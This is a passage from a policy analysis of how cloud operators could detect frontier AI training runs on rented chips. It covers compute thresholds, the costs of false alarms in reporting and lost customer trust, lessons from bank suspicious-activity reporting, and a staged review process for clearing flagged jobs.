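It also needs a probability that reflects the operator's own customers, which a classifier's score usually doesn't. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives each window a probability of training, and an operator can move the alarm point without retraining it. But they weighted their data so that the classes counted equally. If a score of 90% is based on training and other work being equally common, training is nine times as likely as other work to produce that reading. For a target with prior odds of 1 to 999, the same reading gives a probability of only 0.9%. After the size filter, it gives 50%.

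### Raising or lowering the legal threshold

Legislators can also change the number of flags by moving the FLOP threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what someone can measure. Training compute is easier to measure than danger, but the relation between the two changes every year.

A higher threshold flags fewer ordinary customers. At their 16-bit peak, about 3,900 H100s can perform 10²⁵ operations in a month, and about 39,000 can perform 10²⁶. A ceiling test set at 10²⁶ would clear the customer with 10,000 H100s for a month and the planned European project that would use 2.9 million H100-hours to generate synthetic data, but not the largest inference fleets.

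Raising the threshold also keeps the number of regulated models manageable. Kumar and Manning warn that a fixed threshold could strain regulators and burden a growing number of developers, though they also mention lighter duties for less risky models as an alternative to raising it. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed for a higher EU threshold to ease the load on local companies. He adds that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio support a revision, and that the Commission can make one by itself through a delegated act, without reopening the law. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to a revision as of April 2026.

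The main argument against raising the threshold is that developers keep needing less computation to reach the same capability. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 per year, while Epoch AI gives a lower range of 1.8 to 5.3. At a factor of 3, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about two years. The same tenfold drop would take nearly four years at a factor of 1.8 and about seven months at 60. So even if the threshold stays at 10²⁶, more capable models will fall below it each year.

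Besides efficiency gains, developers can use other techniques to stay below a training threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computation when the model answers. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the EU could lower its threshold in response to the efficiency of the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

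Some proposals for international agreements would set much lower thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. Those four would prohibit training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and the strictest would also regulate training from 10²² FLOP and clusters from 16 H100s. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days.

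A line that low would change which flags count as errors. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 jobs are frontier runs and 40% of the rest are smaller training runs. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would flag about 4,150 jobs. If only frontier runs count, 0.2% of those flags are correct. If the line is low enough to count all training runs, 96% are correct, because hardly any training falls below it. But somebody would still have to handle more than 4,000 flags a year from one operator.

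A threshold can also move with the frontier. Kumar and Manning calculate that a rule covering every new model within a factor of 10 of the largest run so far would catch a median of 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, with 90% intervals from 6 to 35. That would suit a regulator with a fixed staff. But the threshold would rise while efficiency gains made the models below it more capable. If the largest run grows fivefold per year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would go from 5 × 10²⁵ to 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP in two years. If efficiency also triples each year, a model just below the new threshold could match one that would take about 10²⁸ FLOP to train today, over 20 times the largest known run. Such a rule makes much more sense if the danger comes from a model being ahead of others than if it comes from what the model can do.

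False alarms are a poor reason to raise the legal threshold when an operator can reduce them by measuring run sizes more accurately. On Kumar and Manning's medians, raising it from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ would also exempt about 15 of the 32 new models in 2026, including any that an operator had identified correctly. The better reason is that models just above the old threshold have become ordinary and regulators learn little from their developers' reports. Whether that is true depends on what those models can do, so it needs rechecking as training methods improve. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* that regulators and expert groups regularly review the EU threshold for this purpose.

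## What a false alarm costs in reporting and in customer trust

How sure an operator should be before it raises an alarm depends on how much a false alarm costs. The $20,000 and $200,000 figures in the examples above were invented. At official wage rates, a mistaken report takes roughly $10,000 of staff time. Cutting off a customer with 10,000 H100s costs that much in about half an hour, so the total cost depends heavily on whether the customer can keep working while the agency reads the report.

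Neither of the two US proposals of 2024 took effect, so most of the evidence on burden and trust consists of forecasts, many from companies that would have had to comply. Banks have reported suspicious customers since the 1990s, and their experience provides some measured evidence, though about a very different kind of customer.

### One wrong flag

Suppose an operator flags a laboratory that rents 10,000 H100s for a hyperparameter sweep. A manager checks the billing records and telemetry and calls the customer. A lawyer works out whether the rule requires a report and which details the operator may disclose. The operator files the report, the agency questions the laboratory, and two officials eventually conclude that none of the runs was large enough to matter.

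The table gives estimated costs for these steps. The hourly rates, the filing time and the agency's review time come from the cost analysis that the Department of Commerce (2024) published with its January proposal. The other hours are assumptions.

| Step | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's manager checks the job | 16 hours at $118 | $1,888 |
| Operator's lawyer gives advice | 8 hours at $157 | $1,256 |
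| Operator files the report | 20 minutes at $118 per hour | $39 |
| Customer's manager and lawyer answer questions | 24 hours at $118, 16 hours at $157 | $5,344 |
| Two officials review the report | 20 hours in total at $102.30 | $2,046 |
| Total | | $10,573 |

Filing takes by far the least effort of any step. A form that takes the operator 20 minutes to file takes the agency 20 hours to handle. An operator that reports every doubtful job without checking it first shifts nearly all of the burden to the customer and the agency.

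The table leaves out what the laboratory has to reveal. To show that its runs are small, it might have to list the models it is training and how long each run takes, and a competitor could learn a lot from that. The September proposal would have collected the same kinds of information from developers as Executive Order 14110, and the Bureau of Industry and Security called that information "extremely sensitive" (Federal Register, 2024). Questions about model weights and safety tests wouldn't apply to a climate institute or a film studio, but either would still have to explain what its chips were doing, which might mean describing unpublished research or an unannounced film.

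### Stopping the job

At $2 per H100-hour, the laboratory's 10,000 chips cost $20,000 per hour. A one-day suspension would waste $480,000 of computing time, and a one-week suspension would waste $3.4 million. The $20,000 false alarm in the earlier example costs as much as one hour of suspension, and the $200,000 false alarm costs as much as ten hours.

The rental price is only a rough guide to the damage, which also depends on what the chips are running. The laboratory can resume its runs from their checkpoints, so it mainly loses time. If the same chips serve a chatbot, its users lose the service immediately, and if they produce a weather forecast, a day's delay leaves it with very little use.

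In the earlier example, an operator with 10,000 large jobs raised 306 false alarms in a year. At $10,573 each, these would cost about $3.2 million in staff time. If the operator also suspended each customer for one day, and the typical customer had 1,000 chips, the wasted computing time would add another $14.7 million. With the size filter, which left about three false alarms, staff time would cost about $32,000 and wasted computing time about $144,000.

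The January proposal treated reporting a job separately from stopping it. The Secretary of Commerce could have limited or prohibited an account only with reasonable grounds to conclude that someone was using it for malicious cyber activity. A report of a large training run would hardly have met that test by itself. Some customers could still have lost service for reasons unrelated to their own work. SIIA (2024), a trade group for software and information companies, notes that operators would have had to drop a foreign reseller within 30 days if it failed to comply with the rules on checking customers' identities. The reseller's honest customers would then have needed a new supplier.

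A mistake under the export rule of November 2026 could be more serious, because the operator may need a license to keep serving the customer. If an operator in Singapore wrongly concludes that a tenant is training models for a Chinese company, it might cut the tenant off to avoid breaking the law. The false alarm would then do as much damage as a suspension, even though the operator never filed a report.

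### The official estimates

The two US proposals placed their duties on different companies, so their estimates measure different things.

| | January 2024 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who would report | US cloud operators, on their foreign customers | Developers and owners of large clusters, on themselves |
| Companies affected | 25 to 1,837 | 0 to 15 |
| Estimated burden | $270,672 to $171.7 million per year | 5,000 hours per year for all companies together |
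| Timing | A report for each covered training run | Every quarter, with 30 days to answer questions |

The January range is wide because the Department of Commerce didn't know how many companies resell cloud services. Its upper figure includes all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the United States, though it thought most of them would not be affected. In both the low and high estimates, only about 9% of the cost is for processing reports from foreign resellers and reports on training runs. Nearly all the rest is for checking customers' identities, so the total is a poor guide to the cost of detecting training.

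The estimate for the reports looks low for an operator with an inaccurate classifier. The Department allowed each operator between 28 and 80 hours a year for all of this processing, including legal advice. An operator that filed a report for each of the 316 flags in the earlier example, assuming they all concerned foreign customers, would spend about 105 hours on the forms alone, at 20 minutes each. That estimate also seems to leave no time for finding out what the customer is doing, which takes up most of the operator's time in the laboratory example.

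The Department's figures for its own work are inconsistent. It expected 500 notifications, with two officials each spending ten hours on every one, at $102.30 per hour. That comes to about $1.02 million, but the Department gives a total of $409,200, which would be correct for four hours each. It also said it lacked the data to put a monetary value on the benefits, so its analysis can't show whether they would have justified even the lower cost.

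In October 2024, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, disputed the September estimate of 5,000 hours. In *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), it divided the total by 15 companies to get 333 hours each and said that this "vastly underestimates" the work, but it did not offer its own figure. At the January proposal's wage rates, 333 hours cost between $39,000 and $52,000. Even ten times that amount would be trivial for a company like OpenAI, which spends billions of dollars a year on computing.

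The hours spent on reporting are therefore a weak objection to asking the largest developers to report on themselves. They matter more for smaller companies that an operator flags by mistake, and for the bureau. CCIA also pointed out that the bureau would have to review large amounts of information quickly every quarter.

After its last reportable activity, a company would have had to confirm by email in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing to report. A developer that announced a run of more than 10²⁶ operations and then canceled it would have kept emailing the bureau for almost two years. Each email would have taken minutes, but someone at the bureau would have had to keep track of them.

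CCIA asked for reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer questions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which represents American businesses, also found quarterly reports unjustified and wanted annual ones. The bureau wanted quarterly reports so that it would have timely information on the safety and security of large models. Since each notice would have covered plans for the next six months, two notices a year would have left no gap as long as companies' plans didn't change. With one notice a year, a developer could have planned and finished a 70-day run in the six months the notice didn't cover, and the bureau would have learned about it afterward.

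### What operators said they could see

The January proposal would have made operators responsible for judging what their customers were training, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued* explains. In a joint letter, CCIA (2024) and other industry groups objected that cloud companies "do not readily have access" to details such as customers' AI training practices.

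This is compatible with the interviews by Heim and colleagues, in which many operators said they already collect telemetry. The letter was about information that telemetry doesn't reveal, such as what a model is for or how the customer protects it. An operator could often have noticed a run it might need to report but lacked the information to fill in the report.

The trade group i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) proposed letting operators rely on customers' certifications about their own models. This would have been cheap and would have protected operators from penalties for honest mistakes, but a customer that wanted to hide a training run could have signed a false certification.

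The proposal would have required operators to report a covered training run when they had "knowledge" of it, which, as under the export rule of November 2026, includes awareness of a high probability. An operator whose size filter and classifier together gave a 78% probability of frontier training would have had trouble claiming that it didn't know, while one that never ran a classifier would have had a better excuse. A rule like this can discourage operators from using the measurements that would make their flags more accurate.

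The definition of a covered model was another source of false alarms. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a civil-liberties organization, objected to the phrase "potential capabilities that could be used" in malicious cyber activity. The proposal's examples of such activity included generating misinformation, which almost any model that writes text can do. CDT concluded that the government might receive the details of any foreign customer that rented enough computing power to train a large model.

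Industry groups and researchers largely agreed on using a compute threshold to narrow the reporting requirement. BSA, a software trade group, suggested limiting reports to foreign customers with access to a very large, defined amount of computing power, such as the 10²⁶ operations in Executive Order 14110. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommended that the bureau set a compute threshold and adjust it over time (CSET, 2024). Such a threshold would have worked like the size filter in the earlier example.

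### Privacy and trust

CDT's main objection was that the reports would be illegal. The Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law, protects the customer records of companies that offer storage or computing to the public. The government normally needs a subpoena, a court order or a warrant to obtain a customer's name, address and payment details from these companies. Under the January proposal, operators would have sent these details to the Department of Commerce without any of these. The law makes exceptions for emergencies and for customers who consent, but CDT argued that neither applied.

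If CDT is right, the problem affects correct flags as much as false ones, but a wrongly flagged customer loses this protection without having done anything the rule was meant to catch. CDT proposed that the government instead request the records in individual cases, with a subpoena or, in some national security investigations, a letter with similar force. However, the government needs a reason to look at a particular customer before it can do that, and the reports were supposed to supply that reason.

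Operators would also have had to keep identity records on foreign customers for two years after an account closed, including payment details and the internet addresses that customers connected from. CDT warned that the records would attract hackers, though it did not consider the requirement illegal. In April, CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) on the January proposal raised the related concern that other governments could demand access to the records or pass similar rules to find dissidents and journalists. Both groups also expected conflicts with the EU's data protection law, which requires companies to limit the personal data they keep.

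The September proposal gave the reported information more protection, at least in law. The law behind it prohibited the government from publishing the information unless the President decided that keeping it secret would harm national defense. CCIA still wanted the bureau to describe its security measures, explicitly exempt the reports from freedom-of-information requests and provide a safer way than email to submit them.

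CCIA commented that the AI reports "will compromise the public's trust" in American cloud companies, and CDT thought foreign customers might move to other providers, some of them less secure. These are predictions, and neither group estimated how many customers would leave. CCIA's members include major cloud operators, which have an interest in avoiding the rule, but CDT has no such interest and reached a similar conclusion.

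Monitoring could drive away some customers who are never flagged. A foreign bank or a rival AI developer may dislike having a cloud provider watch its work for signs of anything the provider should report to the US government, even if the provider never reads its data. A more accurate classifier would therefore solve only part of the problem. But few companies can supply 10,000 H100s at short notice, so the customers a training rule is aimed at may have less choice than someone renting a single server.

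CSET advises working with allies on shared requirements for customer identification and AI reporting. If operators in Japan and Europe had the same duties, a customer would gain less by leaving an American operator. It could still choose a country outside the agreement, and customers with something to hide would be the most likely to do so.

### What happens when banks report too much

US banks file two main kinds of report. They must report every cash transaction above $10,000, much as an operator might have to report every cluster above a certain size. Criminals get around this by splitting large deposits into smaller ones. Since 1996, banks have therefore also had to file a suspicious activity report on anything they think looks like money laundering, and the rules deliberately leave "suspicious" vague. An operator that flags a job because its telemetry resembles frontier training would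 be making a similar judgment.

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts 2006) formally models how such reports can become useless. A bank pays to monitor a transaction, receives an imperfect signal of whether it is money laundering, and then decides whether to pay to file a report. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, and uses this to decide how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it proves money laundering that the bank didn't report, but there is no fine for reporting an innocent customer.

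If there is no fine, the bank has no reason to monitor anything. If the fine is moderate, the bank monitors its customers and reports those that look suspicious, so the government can concentrate on them. If the fine is very high, the bank also reports transactions that look innocent, because it might be wrong about them. In the extreme case it reports everything, and the government is no better informed than if it had received no reports.

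The bank starts to report innocent-looking transactions when the fine it expects for staying silent exceeds the cost of a report. This gives an upper limit for a useful fine:

Highest useful fine = cost of a report / (chance that an innocent-looking case is guilty × chance that the government finds out)

The model can also describe cloud operators if unreported frontier runs take the place of money laundering. Suppose the size filter has left 100 jobs, 10 of which are frontier runs. Monitoring a job costs the operator $1,000, a report costs $3,000, and the government discovers one in ten of the frontier runs that the operator fails to report. In the table, a classifier with 97% accuracy catches 97% of frontier runs and wrongly flags 3% of other jobs. All of these inputs are assumptions except the 97%, which is close to Rahman and Tajdari's results.

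| Classifier's accuracy | Lowest fine that makes monitoring worthwhile | Fine above which the operator reports every job |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | $141,000 | $8.8 million |
| 70% | $289,000 | $660,000 |

A legislator can set the fine too high or too low by a large factor and still get useful reports with the better classifier, but has little room for error with the worse one. The tested classifiers also flag smaller training runs, so an operator that relied only on one of them could well be closer to the second row.

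The model also predicts that fines should fall as the harm gets worse, because the government investigates more harmful activity more heavily by itself and is more likely to discover a case that the bank missed. If the government in the example found half of the unreported runs instead of a tenth, the better classifier's upper limit would drop from $8.8 million to $1.8 million. A legislator who responded to a dangerous new AI model by raising both fines and inspections could therefore end up with less information.

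US figures from around 2000 fit the model. Reports by banks and similar institutions grew by an average of about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Fines rose steeply over the same period, reaching $50 million for one bank. But prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. The Treasury agency that collects the reports complained in 2005 that banks were filing them to protect themselves, whether or not they suspected anything. One well-known false report named Bob Dole, a former majority leader of the US Senate.

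The decline in prosecutions has other possible explanations. Takáts assumes that the amount of money laundering stayed roughly constant, which is hard to verify because laundering is secret. Prosecutors may also have changed their priorities after the attacks of September 2001. Takáts also describes the evidence as scattered.

*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) provides evidence that pressure can improve reporting. It compares Italian banks before and after inspections and finds that inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities then took action against them. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is consistent with Takáts's model, which predicts that stronger incentives help up to a point, and suggests that the Italian banks had not yet reached that point.

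Takáts proposes lower fines, a period without fines for banks that report well, and a fee for each report. The fee would make the bank pay for the attention its report takes away from other reports. In the laboratory example, the agency's review cost about $2,000, so a fee of that size would give the operator a reason to check doubtful jobs before filing. The agency could return the money to the industry as a whole, because the fee only has to discourage unnecessary reports.

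### Why operators are not banks

Very large cloud customers are much rarer than bank transactions. The yearly increase in suspicious activity reports after 2001 was about 140 times the 316 flags that the operator in the earlier example raised in a year. At 20 hours per report, 316 flags would take about three full-time officials. With the size filter, 13 flags would take one official less than two months. An agency could read all of these carefully even if most were wrong. The workload would become difficult only if the rule also covered small training runs. The roughly 4,150 flags in the very low threshold example would need about 40 officials for a single operator.

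A bank in Takáts's model can't explain in a short report everything it knows about a customer, and nobody can reconstruct its suspicion afterward. An operator with 13 flags could attach weeks of telemetry to each and talk to the agency about the difficult cases. It could also rank the flags by probability, so the agency could tell doubtful reports from strong ones. Each report would then lose much less of its value as the number of reports grew.

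A correct flag may also be less useful than it is in banking. Money laundering is a crime, while a frontier training run is usually legal, and its developer may already have reported it to the authorities, in which case the flag would only confirm what the agency already knew. The useful flags are for runs that developers should have reported but didn't, and these are presumably rarer than frontier runs as a whole.

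Operators also have more to lose from each report than banks do. A bank has so many customers that losing one hardly matters, but a tenant with 10,000 H100s pays about $175 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. In the earlier example, an expected loss of $200,000 in business per report would raise the fine at which the operator starts reporting every job from $8.8 million to about $580 million. An operator in that position is more likely to underreport than overreport.

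## How a flagged job can be cleared

An operator that finds out what a flagged job is before reporting it can avoid sending the agency a wrong report and may keep the customer. But the review can expose part of the customer's work, so it makes sense for the operator to start with records it already has and ask for more only while doubt remains.

In the process Heim and colleagues outline for commercial clouds, the operator collects a declaration from the customer, checks it with automated classification, and investigates further if the result is uncertain. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers agreements between rival states. Inspectors would first ask for clarification and could then move on to focused investigations, more intrusive checks and, in an emergency, a pause of the whole cluster.

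The table combines the two approaches. Attestation is a statement about a job that the hardware itself produces and signs.

| Step | What goes in | What it can settle | What it reveals about the customer | Available today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the flag with the declaration and contract | Order, dates, stated purpose | Jobs that the customer has already explained or reported | Little beyond the stated purpose | Yes, if the operator collects declarations |
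| 2. Watch for longer and add other signals | Days of power, network and storage records | Chance errors, many sweeps and ensembles | Number, size and timing of jobs | Yes, though server readings are often missing |
| 3. Ask for evidence | Job logs, saved files, a short rerun | Most remaining doubts about type and size | Methods, possibly unpublished work | Yes, if the customer agrees |
| 4. Obtain attestation | Signed records from the chips | Which program ran, how much it computed | Only the facts in the statement | Only in part |
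| 5. Have a person decide | Everything collected so far | Whether to clear, keep watching or report | The evidence, to one more reader | Yes |
| 6. Record the outcome and allow an appeal | Decision, reasons, objections | Repeated flags and wrong decisions | A lasting file on the customer | Yes, with ordinary staff |

Attestation could reveal less than the evidence in step 3. It comes later only because it is hard to get, so an operator whose hardware supports it should offer it first.

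### Declarations that telemetry can contradict

If a customer declares only "AI research", that could describe almost any job. "We are doing 64 training runs on 256 chips each" is more useful because the operator can check it against network records. If the records show separate groups of 256 H100s, each group could perform at most 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 70 days at its 16-bit peak. As long as the customer doesn't later combine the groups' weights, none of the runs can reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the operator can clear the job without further checks.

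Heim and colleagues give a similar example, in which a customer declares that it is training several small models rather than one large one, and the operator investigates only if its own measurements don't match the declaration. They also suggest that before operators provide chips for a run above a reporting threshold, they ask for proof that the customer has notified the government. A later flag on that run would need no review, because the government would already know about it.

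If the declaration is vague, the operator can watch the job for longer, which removes chance errors. But if a job always looks like training to the classifier, the operator needs a different kind of evidence, such as traffic between servers or the files the job writes.

### Evidence from the customer

Banks ask clients to explain suspicious transactions, and Heim and colleagues suggest that operators do the same with computing jobs. One useful test is whether the declared work explains the hours on the bill. Baker and colleagues give a formula for this:

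Chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

The result depends heavily on the assumed utilization. StepFun's sweep took nearly one million GPU-hours and at most 7.4 × 10²³ FLOP. At 40% utilization, that many operations would take only about 520,000 GPU-hours, so an honest customer would seem to be hiding almost half of its computing. At 20%, they would account for all the hours. But if an operator assumes 20%, a customer who achieves 40% could hide another job of the same size. Baker and colleagues recommend using a utilization that customers can achieve in practice, and helping inefficient customers to reach it.

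Repeating a small part of the work is a stronger test. For a training job, the reviewer picks a checkpoint at random, runs the customer's code from there and checks whether the result roughly matches the next checkpoint. Baker and colleagues warn that a customer might be able to fake checkpoints that pass, so the reviewer would also have to examine the code and data.

To repeat inference exactly, the reviewer needs the original prompts, the same random numbers, the same grouping of requests into batches, and arithmetic that rounds the same way. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing prompts and answers adds about 0.01% to the cost of inference. However, some AI companies let customers opt out of having their data kept, and the reviewer may then have nothing to repeat.

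A customer may also hesitate to show its code to an operator that develops competing models. It could give the evidence to an independent auditor instead. Baker and colleagues describe another solution, a "trusted cluster", where the reviewer supplies and guards the chips while the customer controls what information leaves. The customer's files go in, and the only output might be a "yes" or "no".

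### What a chip could attest

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how a chip could sign a statement about its work. The chip creates a pair of matching keys, keeps one secret and shares the other in advance. While a job runs, a protected part of the chip records measurements such as clock cycles. The chip signs them with the secret key, and the reviewer uses the shared key to check that they came from that chip and that nobody has changed them.

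A signed count of operations could resolve many errors about a job's size, because the reviewer would no longer have to rely on an upper limit that assumes the chips ran at full speed. O'Gara and colleagues also consider signed classifications of a job's type, and proofs of details such as which dataset a customer used. A chip could identify a program by its hash, a short code calculated from the program's contents. The hash helps only if the reviewer already knows the program. Any small change to the program also produces a different hash, so a research group that edits its code every day would be hard to clear this way.

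A customer could also leave out some of its chips. If it submits accurate statements from 2,000 chips that ran a simulation, those statements don't show what the other 14,384 chips it rented were doing. A cloud operator can catch this more easily than an international inspector can, because it knows exactly which chips the customer had and can ask for a continuous record from each one.

The technology was only partly ready in 2025. O'Gara and colleagues report that the H100 can encrypt data traveling between a single GPU and its host computer, but that protecting a job on several GPUs would probably require encrypting the links between them too. They list using the technology across many servers as an open research question. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted related technology with Anthropic and the organization OpenMined for running safety tests without exposing confidential data.

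Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips or the next generation are secure enough for agreements between states. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in this kind of security technology from Intel and AMD. Such vulnerabilities are less of a problem for clearing ordinary customers, because a film studio, for example, has no reason to break into the security hardware of thousands of rented chips. Attestation could therefore become useful to cloud operators well before a government would trust it to check a rival.

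### The decision and the appeal

Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error leads to a report to a regulator, which is a good reason to have a person make the final decision. The reviewer can clear the job, keep watching it or report it. Heim and colleagues also mention milder measures than cutting a customer off, such as slowing its access or limiting the chips available for the suspicious job until the review is over. Even these can be expensive for an honest customer, so they make more sense when the evidence is strong.

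The reviewer should be independent if the operator has a stake in the customer. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI, and Heim and colleagues think such ties give the operator and customer an unusually strong incentive to collude on false reports.

If the operator records its decision to clear a job, the same harmless job doesn't have to go through a full review every month. The record should cover a particular program at a particular scale, not the whole account. Some operators have to keep files on their customers anyway. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security expects companies covered by its new export rule to keep records of the checks data centers run on their customers, including who owns those customers.

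Heim and colleagues include "a process for appeal and corrective action" in their sketch of a broader regulatory system. A wrongly flagged customer should be able to appeal to someone who did not make the first decision, and if the appeal succeeds, any report the agency has received should also be corrected. The customer needs to know the reasons for the flag to challenge it, but if operators explain exactly which readings triggered it, customers with something to hide can learn to avoid them. As a compromise, operators could tell the customer which part of its declaration seems doubtful without disclosing the classifier's settings.

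### The question most likely to settle each case

The reviewer doesn't need to ask every customer for every kind of evidence, because each type of look-alike job except synthetic data generation has at least one feature that would be hard to imitate in a frontier training run. With synthetic data generation, the difficulty is what happens after the data is generated.

| Look-alike | Question | Best evidence |
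|---|---|---|
| Chatbot fleet | Do users' requests account for the load? | Hourly token counts next to the power log |
| Synthetic data generation | What will happen to the text? | None while the job is running |
| Hyperparameter sweep | Does each run have its own checkpoints? | List of runs with model sizes and dates |
| Fine-tuning platform | How large is the largest job? | Job records without customers' names |
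| Recommender training | What does the model produce? | Sample of the output |
| Large simulation | Does one saved state lead to the next? | Short rerun from a saved state |
| Ensemble of simulations | Do the members run without exchanging data? | Network records |
| Rendering | Do the finished frames account for the hours? | Number of frames and time per frame |

### One weather simulation, from flag to record

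Suppose a forecasting company rents 20,480 GH200 chips for 20 days to simulate the weather of past years. The chips could perform at most 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, so the operator can't rule out a training run above the EU threshold. A classifier detects power dips every few seconds and flags the job as training.

The company declared the job as "global weather simulation", and its contract lists smaller rentals for the same purpose. This makes the declaration plausible, but a forecaster could also be training an AI model of the atmosphere. The operator then checks several days of network records. The company's program uses Fourier transforms, so its traffic could look like that of a large mixture-of-experts model. Readings from the matrix units would probably show whether the job is AI training, but the operator can't see them because the company rents bare metal.

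Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to check work that doesn't involve AI, including a rerun similar to the one for training and, if the work isn't sensitive, looking at it directly. Little of the forecaster's work is sensitive, so it agrees to show its files. If its program is as fast as ICON, 20 days of computing should produce about eight years of simulated weather. The forecaster has saved the full state of the atmosphere every 100 simulated days, in 29 files, along with hourly maps of wind and temperature.

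The reviewer picks five of the files at random. Starting from each file, the company runs one simulated hour on the same chips, and the reviewer compares the result with the stored maps. Each simulated hour takes about 25 seconds to run, so all five use about 700 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the check costs about $1,400, not counting the time needed to load the files, compared with nearly $20 million for the full rental.

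The files don't have to account for the entire rental. If they cover six simulated years, they account for 15 of the 20 days. In the other five days, the chips could have performed at most 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP at their 16-bit peak, which is below the EU threshold.

Attestation could confirm that the same program ran on all 20,480 chips throughout the 20 days. If the hardware can't provide it, the reviewer has to estimate how often a faked simulation would pass the file test, which nobody has measured. Suppose the classifier's flag left a 78% probability of frontier training, as in the earlier example with a size filter. If a customer secretly training a model were one hundredth as likely to pass the test as an honest forecaster, passing would lower that probability to about 3.5%. An operator with an alarm point of 50% would clear the job, but a regulator with an alarm point of 2% would want more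 evidence. If the secret trainer were one thousandth as likely to pass, the probability would be about 0.4%, and both would clear it.

The operator records that it has cleared this program on up to 20,480 chips, and sets a date for the next check. If the reviewer had reported the job anyway, the company could appeal with the same files. It should be able to keep computing during the appeal, since each day of suspension would waste about $980,000 of rented capacity.

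### Sparing ordinary customers the review

Operators and regulators could also keep many harmless jobs from reaching the review by collecting declarations before work starts, exempting some kinds of work, or approving known customers in advance.

Prior declarations would help most with smaller training jobs. In the earlier example of 100 large jobs, the classifier flagged 10 frontier runs, 36 smaller training jobs and 2 jobs of other kinds. If all 36 smaller customers had declared the size of their runs and network records had matched, only 12 flags would be left, and 10 of them would be correct. However, all 100 customers would have to file a declaration, including the 52 whose jobs the classifier would not have flagged. The operator would also still have to check some declarations, because plans can change within a couple of months and customers can lie.

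An exempt category gives customers certainty before they order any chips and requires them to reveal little more than the kind of work they do. The export rule of November 2026 includes such a category for commercial recommender systems, as Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney note. But categories become outdated. A regulator that exempted "weather forecasting" with physical simulations in mind would now also exempt companies that train neural networks to predict the weather. An exemption can also give customers a reason to mislabel other work. Categories are safest where the hardware limits what the customer can do, as with rendering on graphics chips that lack fast links.

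Approving customers in advance means checking them thoroughly once and then leaving them alone for a while. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the bureau has withdrawn, offered something similar to data center companies. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), a company with "universal" status could have built data centers in most of the world with a single authorization. In return, it would have had to report to the bureau and keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and certain partner countries.

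Conditions like these suit a company that already has data centers on several continents. Even a simpler approval process for cloud customers would favor large incumbents. If approval cost $100,000, it would add 0.06% to the annual bill for 10,000 H100s, but 0.7% to the bill of a newcomer that rents the same chips for one month. The newcomer might also wait longer for approval than its job takes. Large AI developers, which are the most likely to carry out a frontier run, would be among the customers that find approval easiest.

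Prior declarations are the best general solution of the three because each declaration covers a specific job and gives the operator something to check. Approval works better for establishing a customer's identity and ownership, since these change less often than the jobs it runs.

### Generated text with no known use

Suppose a customer uses the 405-billion-parameter generator from the earlier example to write 8 trillion tokens of text, a job of about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The customer truthfully declares that it is producing text for sale. The network records show no exchange of gradients, a rerun reproduces a sample of the text, and the chips sign a statement naming the model. The reviewer can be certain that the job is inference and still not know whether it will count toward the training compute of a new model.

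Under the EU's rules, whether generating synthetic text counts as training depends on what someone later does with the text. A customer who plans to sell the text may not know this yet, because it may not have found a buyer. Baker and colleagues consider the distinction between training and inference too coarse for most of the rules they study, partly because synthetic data may become a larger part of training.

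Attestation could in principle connect the two jobs, with one signed statement identifying the generated text and another identifying the data used in the later training run. But the later developer would also need chips that can sign such statements, and a simple comparison of hashes would fail if anyone filtered or rewrote the text. The operator that hosted the generation can only close its review with "inference, later use unknown". A developer that trains on the text can include the 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in its own total only if the seller tells it how much computation went into it.
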